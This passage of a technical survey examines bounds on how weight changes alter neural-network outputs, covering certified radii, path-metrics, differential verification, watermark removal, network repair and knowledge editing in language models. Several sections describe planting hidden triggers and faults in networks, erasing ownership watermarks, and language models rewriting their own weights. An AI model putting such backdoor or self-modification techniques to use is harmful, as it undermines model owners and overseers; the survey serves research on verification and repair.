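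4. Work backwards from a score. To bound it from below, use a unit's lower line where its effect on the score is positive and its upper line where the effect is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the changed weights that never exceeds the true score. The opposite choices give an upper bound for each rival.
5. Find the worst case of these weighted sums, which takes one short formula for each class.
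6. Repeat with other values of t, using binary search, to find the largest one that passes.

For the toy network's hidden layer, this gives the exact tie distance of 2/7, because no ReLU can switch at a smaller distance. At larger distances, the lines introduce an error. At t = 0.5, the sum entering h₂ ranges from −1.5 to 5.5. At −1.5, the true output is 0, but the lower line gives −1.18. In a deep network, many units have sums that could take either sign, and their errors accumulate.

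The theorem also covers norms other than L∞, with the limit applied separately to each unit's incoming weights. Weng and colleagues extend it to convolutional layers and other activation functions, and they add interval propagation for changes to two or more layers. But their printed formula for the lower end of each interval adds a term that it should subtract. If only the toy network's output layer changes, the formula gives 2 + 2t as the lower bound on the score of class 2, although the score can fall to 2 − 2t.

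### Certified radii in a ten-layer network

The experiments compared the certified radii with the sizes of the weight changes made by the fault sneaking attack, which gives chosen images new labels while keeping the labels of others unchanged. The networks had ten fully connected layers, and the attack changed one of the last four layers at a time. The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with all sizes measured in the L∞ norm.

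| Layer changed | Digits, certified radius | Digits, size of attack | Photographs, certified radius | Photographs, size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

For layer 7 of the digit classifier, the weight change found by the attack is 21,000 times the certified radius, so the two numbers bound the true distance only very loosely. The results are similar for two other datasets, one of clothing images and one of house numbers.

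No ReLU follows the output layer, so the method's bound there is the exact distance, m/(2‖h‖₁). The attack on the digit classifier's output layer used a change almost nine times as large. The gap at this layer comes from the attack, which had to do more than change one label and was not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

The attack sizes and the certified radii both shrink towards the earlier layers, and Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack sizes give this some support, since they fall by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4 from layer 10 to layer 7 across the four datasets. The certified radii fall by a factor of about 12 to 44 with every layer, but they are weak evidence because Weng and colleagues attribute this decline to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers.

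### Rounding with a limit on each weight

Rounding weights to save memory changes them all slightly, and Weng and colleagues used their certified radii to guide the rounding. They computed a radius for each layer on 100 training images, took the median, and required every rounded weight to stay within that distance of the original. They then searched for rounded weights that minimised the training loss under this constraint.

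On an eight-layer classifier of house numbers, the constraint raised test accuracy by around 10 percent, close to that of the unrounded network. The exact limit mattered little as long as it was no larger than the certified radii. In a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83.4 percent when the limit was the smallest certified radius among the 100 images and 83.0 percent when it was the largest. Accuracy fell to 82.7, 78.6 and 76.1 percent at two, five and ten times the largest radius.

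This doesn't prove that the rounded network keeps its labels. A median radius covers only about half of the images, and a radius for one layer doesn't cover rounding all layers at once. The finished weights are also unlikely to have met the constraint exactly. A 4-bit layer in their scheme has nine possible values, and a trained layer's weights are very unlikely to each lie within a few millionths of one of these values. The constraint may have helped mainly by pulling the search towards the original weights. Weng and colleagues found that it also improved accuracy on the training images, which they attribute to the search settling in a better local minimum.

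### Limits on the margin

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the change in the margin directly, instead of bounding each score and subtracting. Tsai and colleagues wanted a bound simple enough to use in a training objective. Their theorems cover fully connected networks without biases whose activation functions, like ReLU, are never negative, never decrease, and never increase the difference between two numbers.

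If only one hidden layer changes, with a limit of t on each weight, the margin between two classes changes by at most the product of:

- t
- the sum of the absolute values entering that layer
- the largest row sum of each later hidden layer
- the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights

This is the layer formula with only one layer changing, except that the last factor replaces twice the largest row sum of the output layer. The new factor is never larger, and it is much smaller if the two classes have similar output weights. In the toy network, the new factor makes no difference because the output weights of the two classes are exact opposites. For changes to the hidden layer, the limit is t × 7 × 4 = 28t, which certifies t below 1/7, half the true distance. For changes to the output layer, the limit is 2t‖h‖₁, which gives the exact distance.

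When all layers change, Tsai and colleagues add one such term per layer. The values entering a layer now depend on the changes before it, so the theorem uses the values that would result from adding t to every earlier weight, except that first-layer weights on negative inputs decrease by t. For the toy network, the total is 28t + 2t(2 + 7t), which certifies t below about 0.119, slightly more than the layer formula's 0.114. A third theorem covers changes to any selection of layers by adding only those layers' terms.

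The theorem for all layers is correct for one hidden layer, but as stated it can fail with two. Raising every earlier weight doesn't always produce the largest hidden values, because some later weights are negative. Here is a small counterexample:

1. An input of 1 feeds two hidden units through weights of 1, so both have the value 1.
2. A unit in the second hidden layer subtracts one from the other, which gives 0.
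3. This unit feeds class 1 with weight 0.1 and class 2 with weight −0.1. Both scores are 0, and so is the margin.

If every weight can move by 0.1, the first two units can become 1.1 and 0.9, and the weights on them 1.1 and −0.9. The third unit then rises to 1.21 − 0.81 = 0.4. With output weights of 0.2 and −0.2, class 1 leads by 0.16. The theorem's limit of 0.128 is too low because its hidden values come from adding 0.1 to both of the first weights, which raises the third unit only to 0.22. Replacing these hidden values with the upper ends from interval propagation repairs the bound, which becomes 0.164 in this example.

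The flaw matters less in training, where the bound is a penalty rather than a proof. Tsai and colleagues added two terms to the usual training loss. The first is the bound on how far a weight change can move the margin. The second adds up the largest row and column sums of each layer, because another theorem relates the products of these sums to how much worse a network trained for robustness does on new data.

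They tested this on digit classifiers with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. Their attack repeatedly moved every weight a small step in the direction that raised the loss, up to a fixed distance from its original value. They measured accuracy on test images after 200 steps, for a range of these distances. Averaged over the range, the best network was about twice as accurate as one trained in the usual way. Each of the two added terms helped on its own, but the best results needed both. Rounding the weights to 2 bits also reduced accuracy only a third as much in this kind of network as in an ordinary one.

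Training directly against the attack was not effective. The results support using the penalty to make networks harder to disturb, but they show accuracy under an attack, not certified accuracy.

### Products of weights along paths

Rescaling the hidden units can change all these radii without changing the network's function. The path-metric of Gonon and colleagues is unaffected by such rescaling. A path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. A bias starts an extra path at its own unit. The path-metric between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their path values.

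The toy network has eight paths:

| Path | To class 1 | To class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ through h₁ | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ through h₁ | −2 | 2 |
| x₁ through h₂ | −2 | 2 |
| x₂ through h₂ | 1 | −1 |

To compute a score, we multiply each path's value by its input and add the results for the paths whose hidden units are on. For the input (3, 4), only h₂ is on, so the score for class 1 is 3·(−2) + 4·1 = −2, as before. If we multiply the weights into h₂ by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the two factors cancel in every product, so none of the eight path values changes.

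Gonon and colleagues prove that for two networks f and g with the same architecture, on any input x,

sum of |f(x) − g(x)| over the outputs ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) × path-metric

The theorem's only condition on the weights is that none may change sign, although a weight may start at zero or become zero. It covers ReLU networks with convolutions, max-pooling, and skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. It doesn't cover attention, so it excludes most language models. The constant can't be improved in general, because every architecture has some pair of networks and an input for which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

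A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why the condition on signs is necessary. It computes ReLU(x) when both weights are 1 and −ReLU(−x) when both are −1. The path value is 1 in both cases, so the path-metric between the two networks is 0, but on the input 1 their outputs are 1 and 0.

Many repairs change the signs of weights. For example, the simplest repair of the toy network raises an output weight from −1 to 1.05. We can still apply the theorem in two steps, first setting the weight to 0 and then raising it to 1.05. The steps have path-metrics of 3 and 3.15, so the outputs on the input (3, 4) change by at most 4 × 6.15 = 24.6, compared with an actual change of 4.1.

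Pruning and rounding towards zero never change a sign, and they also make the path-metric easy to compute. They move each path value towards zero or leave it unchanged, so the path-metric is the difference between the two networks' sums of absolute path values. Listing the paths is impractical in a large network, since even one with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs has 1,176,000, but each sum takes only one pass through the network. For the toy network, replacing every weight with its absolute value and entering an input of (1, 1) gives scores of 6 and 6, so the sum is 12. Computing one such sum took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18.

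### Comparison with older bounds

Gonon and colleagues compare their result with an older bound by formula. For a fully connected network without biases, let L be the number of layers of weights, W the number of units in the widest layer, and R a number no smaller than 1 or any row sum in either network. If D is the largest change to any weight, the older limit on the difference in outputs is

(W‖x‖∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L − 1) · D

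The path-metric is at most L·W²·R^(L − 1)·D, so the new bound is smaller than the older one whenever some input coordinate has absolute value at least 1.

The two versions of the toy network from the comparison of weight norms can serve as a numerical example because none of their weights differ in sign. The path-metric between them is 7.5.

| Difference in outputs on (3, 4) | Original scale | h₂ rescaled tenfold in both networks |
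|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 2 |
| Path-metric bound | 30 | 30 |
| Older bound | 324 | 21,600 |

The path-metric bound is about 1/10 of the older one before rescaling and less than 1/700 of it afterward, but it is still 15 times the actual difference. It counts every path, including those through h₁, which is off in both networks. It also multiplies each path by the largest input coordinate, even if the path starts from a smaller one.

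A path-metric can also give a certified radius. The margin can't change by more than the total difference in outputs, so the label can't change if the path-metric's bound on that difference is below the margin. If each weight in the toy network can change by up to t, the path-metric can reach 20t + 8t², which gives a radius of about 0.049, less than half the layer formula's 0.114. The path-metric is better suited to comparing two known networks than to certifying every network in a ball.

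Gonon and colleagues applied it to pruning. They took a trained ResNet-18, removed the weights whose paths contributed least, reset the others to values from early in training, and retrained the network. They compared this with the common method of removing the smallest weights. With 40 percent of the weights removed, accuracy on ImageNet was 68.6 percent for the path method and 68.8 percent for the common one. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the path method chose the same weights and its accuracy stayed the same, while the common method's accuracy fell to 63.1 percent. With 80 percent removed, rescaling lowered the common method's accuracy from 66.5 to 15.8 percent, while the path method's stayed at 66.0 percent.

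### Comparing two given networks over a region

Differential verification takes two networks with the same structure and tries to prove that their outputs differ by less than a chosen tolerance on every input in a region. This is useful to an engineer who has just rounded or repaired a network. The engineer knows which network resulted, so the proof doesn't have to cover every network in a ball, but it does have to cover more than a single input.

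Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, show why verifying the networks separately doesn't work. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a possible difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is at most 0.1, because x is the same in both. Two existing verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, couldn't prove that a network has the same outputs as a copy of itself. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second, while ReluVal ran out of time after several hours.

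ReluDiff pairs each unit in one network with the matching unit in the other and tracks the difference between them:

1. Carry bounds on the differences forward, layer by layer. The two networks' weights are known, so the change Δ in each layer is a list of fixed numbers and not a range.
2. If the bounds at the output are within the tolerance, stop with a proof.
3. Otherwise, try some sample inputs. If the outputs differ by too much on any of them, stop with a counterexample.
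4. If no sample does, split the input region in two and repeat for each half. The split is along the input that seems to have the most influence on the difference, judging by the gap between the two networks' gradients and the width of that input's range.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, each paired with a copy whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. With a limit of 30 minutes per property, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, ReluVal proved 413, and DeepPoly proved fewer than ReluVal. The largest network was a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. ReluDiff proved all 100 properties for it when three pixels could take any value, but only 22 of 100 when every pixel could vary by three gray levels out of 255.

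These proofs don't show that the labels agree. For the digit classifiers, the tolerance was 1 on scores that typically ranged from −10 to 10, and ReluDiff checked only one target class's score. To rule out a label change, one would also have to bound the other classes' scores, and the original margin would have to exceed 2 throughout the region.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tightened the bounds at each ReLU. If the two networks' sums differ by d, their outputs after the ReLU differ by between 0 and d. When d lies between −1 and 3, ReluDiff keeps only the fixed limits −1 and 3. NeuroDiff uses limits that depend on d, such as (d − 3)/4 and 3(d + 1)/4. At d = −1, this lowers the upper limit from 3 to 0. NeuroDiff also represents some of the differences with their own variables, so that later layers can cancel them where they appear with opposite signs.

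The *NeuroDiff* paper compares the methods on a small network with rounded weights and two inputs between −2 and 2:

| Method | Proved range of the difference in outputs |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, limits that depend on d | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with named differences as well | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Across their benchmarks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

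### Which networks and inputs a proof covers

Certified radii and differential verification both bound how much outputs can change, but neither can replace the other. A certified radius applies to a single input, so one computed for a photograph doesn't cover a slightly darker version of it. Differential verification covers every input in a region, but only for the two networks it compares, so the proof doesn't extend even to a network whose weights lie halfway between them.

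| Method | Networks covered | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | every network within the radius | one input |
| Path-metric bound | two given networks with no opposite signs | any input, with a limit that grows with its largest coordinate |
| Differential verification | two given networks | every input in a region |
| BFAVerifier | every allowed flip in one weight or bias at a time | every input in a region |

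A watermark owner doesn't know how a thief will change a copy, so only a proof about a whole set of networks can help in advance. After recovering a suspect copy, the owner can run it on the secret inputs.

The path calculations can handle far larger networks than BFAVerifier, which reached 6 million parameters. Gonon and colleagues scored all the weights of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in 61 milliseconds. But this speed doesn't make the bound tight. The bound was already 15 times too large on the toy network, and a network as deep as VGG16 has vastly more paths to count.

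## Whether the smallest change leaves other behaviour intact

An engineer who repairs a network usually wants its other answers to stay the same but can rarely prove that they will, so a common substitute is to keep the repair small. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely to affect inputs on which the network already behaves acceptably. A network's scores vary continuously with its weights, so a smaller weight change limits how far the scores can move and should flip fewer labels.

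### Which inputs a small repair protects

For changes to the output layer, every input has its own distance to a tie. In L∞ this distance is m/(2‖h‖₁), where m is the input's margin over the runner-up and h is its list of hidden values. A repair of size t can't flip any input whose distance is greater than t, so the smallest repair protects the most inputs. Many of the unprotected inputs may also keep their labels, but we can't tell which from the size of the repair.

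In the toy network, a repair of (3, 4) does not guarantee that any other input keeps its class. An input's L∞ distance there is |h₁ − h₂|/(h₁ + h₂), which never exceeds 1, and (3, 4) is already at 1, so every other input is at least as easy to flip. If class 1 has to win by 0.1, one of the smallest L1 repairs raises the weight from h₂ to class 1 from −1 to 1.05. Class 1 then leads class 2 by 2h₁ + 0.05h₂ on every input. This lead is positive whenever either hidden unit is on, so the repaired network never chooses class 2. The smallest L2 repair of the output layer produces the same lead. The smaller hidden-layer repair from the earlier example avoids this problem.

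The protection also depends on the norm used to measure the change. For the watermark with minimum distances of 35.3 in L1 and 0.32 in L∞, the L1 solution has an L∞ size 110 times the L∞ minimum. The L∞ solution moves almost all 1,500 output weights, so its L1 size can be as large as 480, about 14 times the L1 minimum.

### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

In the full experiment, Goldberger and colleagues directly tested how much other behaviour survives a minimal change. Their watermarked network, with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and ten outputs, classified 97 percent of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. They removed each of its 100 watermarks individually, and many arbitrary sets of them, with the smallest possible change to the output layer, and measured the accuracy on ordinary digits after each removal.

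| Watermarks removed | Norm | Average change | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L∞ | 0.34 | 87 percent | 86 and 88 |
| 1 | L1 | 27.95 | 94 percent | 56 and 97 |
| 5 | L∞ | 0.79 | 59 percent | 47 and 80 |
| 5 | L1 | 118.09 | 86 percent | 51 and 97 |
| 25 | L∞ | 1.86 | 9.5 percent | 0.3 and 41 |
| 100 | L∞ | 2.18 | 5.1 percent | only one set |

Removing any single watermark in L∞ reduced accuracy by about 10 points. Each digit makes up between 9 and 11 percent of the test images, so we would expect this loss if the network had almost stopped predicting the watermark's old label. This is plausible because the solution lowers every weight into that class. Hidden values are never negative after a ReLU, so lowering these weights lowers the class's score on all images, not just the watermark.

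In L1, a nearest modification changes one weight by a large amount. If the hidden unit behind that weight is off for an ordinary image, none of the image's scores change. This would explain why the average loss was only 3 points. The worst case fell to 56 percent, which could happen if the unit is on for many ordinary digits.

Even within one norm, the size of a change was an imperfect guide to how much accuracy a network kept. Going from three watermarks to five raised the average L1 change from 73.5 to 118.1, but average accuracy stayed at 86 percent. Refaeli and Katz's comparison of random and greedy search showed that very large differences in size can still matter. But in Chi and colleagues' tests, even the smallest decoupled repair of a layer sometimes destroyed most of a network's accuracy.

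In one L1 run, the researchers tried to remove five of the 100 watermarks and erased 80, without a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. An unrelated network would match about ten of the 100 planned labels by chance, so the remaining 20 watermarks would be much weaker evidence of ownership than the full set.

Removing all 100 watermarks in L∞ left the network with 5 percent accuracy, half of what guessing would score. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are enough for this network, because removing them all makes it useless. However, they looked for the smallest L∞ change, while a thief would look for the change that reduces accuracy the least. The run that erased 80 watermarks with so little loss of accuracy suggests that these changes can be very different.

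### Listing the answers that must stay

An engineer can state directly which answers a repair must preserve, instead of relying on the change being small. Hsu and colleagues do this with WARP. They tested it on BERT and DistilBERT, two text classifiers built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The classifiers had to decide whether a review is positive or negative, or whether one sentence follows from another. The repair set held between 47 and 108 misclassified texts whose wording an attacker had altered. The remain set, whose labels had to stay the same, held 800 ordinary reviews or 200 ordinary sentence pairs.

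WARP changes the layer before the output layer, which has 768 × 768 weights. The margins are not linear in these weights because an activation function follows them, so the method works with straight-line estimates and corrects them as it goes:

1. For every text in both sets, compute the current margin m and how fast it changes with each unknown.
2. Find the cheapest change that meets the requirements according to these estimates.
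3. Apply the change and measure the margins on the real network. Stop if every text in the repair set has a margin of at least 1. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The second step is a quadratic program. If β is the list of unknowns, and aᵢ and pⱼ are the rates of change for a text in the repair set and a text in the remain set, the program is:

- minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖₂² + λ·(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …)
- for each text in the repair set, mᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1, with ξᵢ ≥ 0
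- for each text in the remain set, mⱼ + pⱼ·β ≥ 0.3

The constants ρ and λ set the penalties for a larger change and for a shortfall ξᵢ. A text in the repair set may fall short for one round, with that penalty, but a text in the remain set may not. In the main experiments, each step had rank two, which reduced the unknowns from 589,824 to 1,536. WARP took four to six rounds and at most 77 seconds.

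The result is not the smallest modification, because each program minimises only its own step, and only within two directions taken from the current weights. A short round of fine-tuning before the first step also gives the layer more influence over the margins.

The margin of at least 1 on the repair set is guaranteed on the real network, because the procedure runs until it is reached. The margin of 0.3 on the remain set is guaranteed only as far as the linear estimates are accurate. On the reviews, 2 of the 800 texts for DistilBERT and 14 of the 800 for BERT ended slightly below 0.3, though all kept their labels. The third guarantee is a radius within which changes to a repaired text's internal representation can't flip its label.

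None of these guarantees covers texts outside the two sets. To measure the effect on such texts, Hsu and colleagues used 2,000 other reviews and 500 other sentence pairs that the network had classified correctly before the quadratic programs ran. They compared WARP with fine-tuning all layers and with LoRA, which uses gradient descent to train a low-rank change to a layer. They applied LoRA to the same layer as WARP.

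| Task and model | Still correct after WARP | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 91.4 percent | 97.5 percent | 93.6 percent |
| Reviews, BERT | 92.7 percent | 98.0 percent | 93.8 percent |
| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 83.8 percent | 97.0 percent | 80.8 percent |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 86.2 percent | 99.0 percent | 87.4 percent |

WARP and full fine-tuning corrected the whole repair set in every case, while LoRA corrected between 45.5 and 91.9 percent of it. WARP was also the most accurate of the three on new altered texts, scoring between 44.1 and 69.0 percent. But in three of the four cases, fine-tuning every layer damaged other answers less than WARP's restricted change to one layer did.

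Hsu and colleagues also varied the number of reviews in the remain set. The table shows how many of the other reviews the network still classified correctly after the repair.

| Reviews in the remain set | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 | 52.9 percent | 50.7 percent |
| 200 | 79.8 percent | 80.7 percent |
| 800 | 91.4 percent | 92.7 percent |
| 2,400 | 95.8 percent | 95.5 percent |

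With no remain set, the repair reversed almost every answer. In a two-class problem, reversing every answer corrects all hundred errors, because every wrong answer becomes right. It also explains why DistilBERT's score on new altered texts rose from 20.9 percent to 79.5 percent, since reversing every answer would give 79.1 percent. Removing requirements from a quadratic program cannot raise its minimum, so for the same starting weights, the repair with no remain set makes the smallest weight change. In this experiment, that change also made most of the classifier's correct answers wrong.

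Larger remain sets protected more of the other reviews, but accuracy on new altered texts fell to 64.3 percent for DistilBERT with 2,400 reviews in the set. Correcting more texts also caused more errors on the other reviews. With 800 reviews in the remain set, 97.9 percent of the other reviews stayed correct after DistilBERT was modified to correct ten texts, compared with 91.4 percent after it was modified to correct all 108.

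A looser condition limits the total loss of accuracy without naming any inputs. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a repair as successful if the rate of the unwanted behaviour falls below one threshold and the loss of accuracy on clean data does not exceed another. They put no limit on the size of the modification. Their method picks out the units that contribute most to the fault and searches for new weights with an evolutionary algorithm. In tests on hidden triggers, adversarial inputs and unfair decisions, accuracy typically fell by less than 2 percent. An accuracy limit still allows individual answers to change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. The data-weighted norm is a compromise between limiting size and limiting behaviour, since it counts weight changes as larger when they disturb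 the network's response to typical inputs.

### Repairs written by language models

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that language models could repair small networks by reading the weights and writing new ones, without gradient descent, a method they called weight-space programming. These repairs often change very few weights, so they can be used to test whether changing so few leaves other behaviour intact.

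In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) used networks with 433 weights and biases. Each network follows four written rules to decide whether a radiotherapy planning request can go to automated planning or needs a specialist. They planted a flaw in each of 18 networks through the training data. Some networks ignored one rule, some applied a dose threshold that was off by 3 gray, and some had a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the rules and the weights but no data or tools, and had to correct any flaw with as few changes as possible.

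It identified 16 of the 18 flaws, missing two of the three triggers, and its repairs removed all 16. The median repair changed 3 parameters, and the largest changed 53. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the 16 repairs broke no correct decisions, and the other two broke 2 and 18. A search of about 20 million further requests per repair found that four of the 16 broke correct decisions.

The choice of units helps explain these results. In four practice networks, the model rebuilt a missing rule from three hidden units per network. Eleven of those twelve units had been active on fewer than 3 percent of requests. Changing a rarely active unit affects few existing decisions, and the new weights made these units respond to the requests the network had got wrong.

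Edits that changed few weights still damaged the network when the diagnosis was wrong. In one trigger network, the language model misidentified a working rule as faulty, and its one-parameter edit broke 1,181 correct decisions. A two-parameter edit to a healthy network broke 2,018. When the researchers made changes of the same number and sizes as the language model's repairs, but at random positions, overall accuracy fell to between 46 and 98 percent. The successful repairs left it at 99.995 percent or more.

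Changing many weights did not necessarily cause damage either. Nusrat and Nusrat fine-tuned the same networks on 200,000 requests labelled according to the rules. With the original training schedule, this changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters, but it repaired all 18 networks in every run and broke a median of 3 correct decisions (maximum 114). The large set of labelled requests constrained the network's behaviour directly, much as a remain set does.

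Some repairs changed few weights but were very large in L∞, with new weights as large as 20 million. These networks worked in ordinary arithmetic, but every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in the standard 16-bit floating-point format, whose largest number is 65,504. In most of these cases the score became undefined and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist, so accuracy fell to 24.8 percent.

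Nusrat and Nusrat did not compare these repairs with the smallest possible ones. The networks were also tiny, and most of the flaws were visible in single units. Other studies from late 2026 had less success with repair.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a 209-weight network that predicts deaths after a brain haemorrhage. The network's training records left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, which lowered the predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of death for that group by 1.6. The table compares attempts to reverse this drop without changing predictions for other patients.

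| Repair | Average rise in the group | Average change for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculation tool | 1.48 to 1.49 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| Script that turns one hidden unit into a switch, 29 weights changed | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| Gradient fine-tuning, 207 weights changed | 1.20 | 0.10 |

With neither the tool nor a stated tolerance, GPT-6 Astra added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds. A continuous network can't jump by 1.6 at age 65, so its worst-case error must be at least 0.8. The edit achieved that minimum, with an error of 0.8 for every patient, but it was useless as a repair.

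A repair can also be too small. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, planted faults in networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games, and asked a mid-sized DeepSeek model to correct them. Reversing the fault took two weight changes, but the median repair made only one. Of 18 attempts, 4 restored optimal play and 3 made play worse. All four successes changed a single weight and, instead of reversing the fault, produced a different strategy that was equally good.

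*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) scores side effects and edit size separately. A 10 percent drop on unrelated tests lowers a repair's score by 20 percent, while using the whole allowance for changed weights lowers it by 10 percent. Five language models averaged between 0.19 and 0.57 out of 1 on the repair tasks, though the top scorer attempted only 9 of the 13. None came close to a gradient-fitted repair of a language model.

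In *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026), a language model repaired faults that researchers had planted in two larger image-and-text models. An accidental clue may have helped it find the faulty weights, because all the clean weights were stored in a 16-bit format and the damaged ones had extra low-order bits. When the weights were rounded to remove this clue, five of six sessions on one of the networks, SmolVLM, returned no edit. Gradient fitting recovered more accuracy on the rounded weights than the language model did even with hints, but it changed nearly every weight it was allowed to edit and restored almost none to its original value.

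*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit themselves. Versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters chose their edits by adding random noise to parts of their weights, and the edits broke both models. Only a version with 27 billion parameters made an edit that improved it.

### Many edits to one language model

Methods such as ROME change a fact in a language model by editing its weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on single edits and long sequences of edits. They checked whether the model gave the new fact, still gave it when the question was reworded, and could reason with it. They also tested mathematical reasoning and measured locality, the share of unrelated questions that still receive the original answer.

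The methods that changed weights consistently damaged core abilities. A simple alternative, which leaves the weights unchanged, stores the new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. It performed better in every condition. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier findings that editing as little as 1 percent of a model's parameters harmed performance on unrelated tasks.

Ren and colleagues argue that the size of an edit matters relative to the usual variation in the layer's outputs, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the output by c in a direction where the usual variation is s, the relative change is c/s. In layer 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest variation was about 130 million times the smallest, so the same shift can be negligible in one direction and very large in another. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT,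 the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the largest relative changes were in the directions with the least variation. A large relative change doesn't prove damage, though, because later layers may barely use that direction. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume these directions are meaningful.

The total size of the edits did predict damage in some experiments. *BetaEdit* (2026) tracks the Frobenius norm of the cumulative weight change over 2,000 edits. Large cumulative changes lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and eventually corrupted the model completely. Methods that protect earlier edits kept the cumulative change smaller and preserved general abilities better than methods that ignore them. Protecting earlier edits can't reduce the smallest change needed for a single edit, but it reduced the total over the sequence. The comparison doesn't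 isolate the effect of size, because the methods also changed the weights in different directions.

A single edit can also be large enough to ruin a model. In a test with *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for examining edits, a ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity fiftyfold. ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, and for this edit both the denominator and the norm of the weight change were about a factor of 1,000 outside the range for harmless edits. An ordinary edit, with a norm inside that range, left perplexity almost unchanged. An unusually large norm is therefore a useful warning that an edit may have damaged the model.

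A normal-sized change to each weight gives less assurance that other behaviour is intact. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that RECT, which uses the size of each weight's change to decide what to update, did not preserve general abilities over long sequences of edits. The paper's explanation is that these abilities depend on how a layer maps one direction to another, not on individual weights. AlphaEdit, which was designed for sequential editing, lasted for more edits than the other methods but eventually failed too. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also finds that most existing methods struggle to make edits succeed in sequences of 6,000.

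Newer methods limit the disturbance more directly. *KLOD* (2026) restricts changes in the model's output probabilities, on the view that small shifts unrelated to each edit may add up over many edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits only stored vectors for particular short word sequences, and penalises large changes to the vectors the model reuses most often. After 5,000 of these edits, the model kept more than 96 percent of its original average score on six general tasks, although its score for recognising paraphrases fell more than the others.
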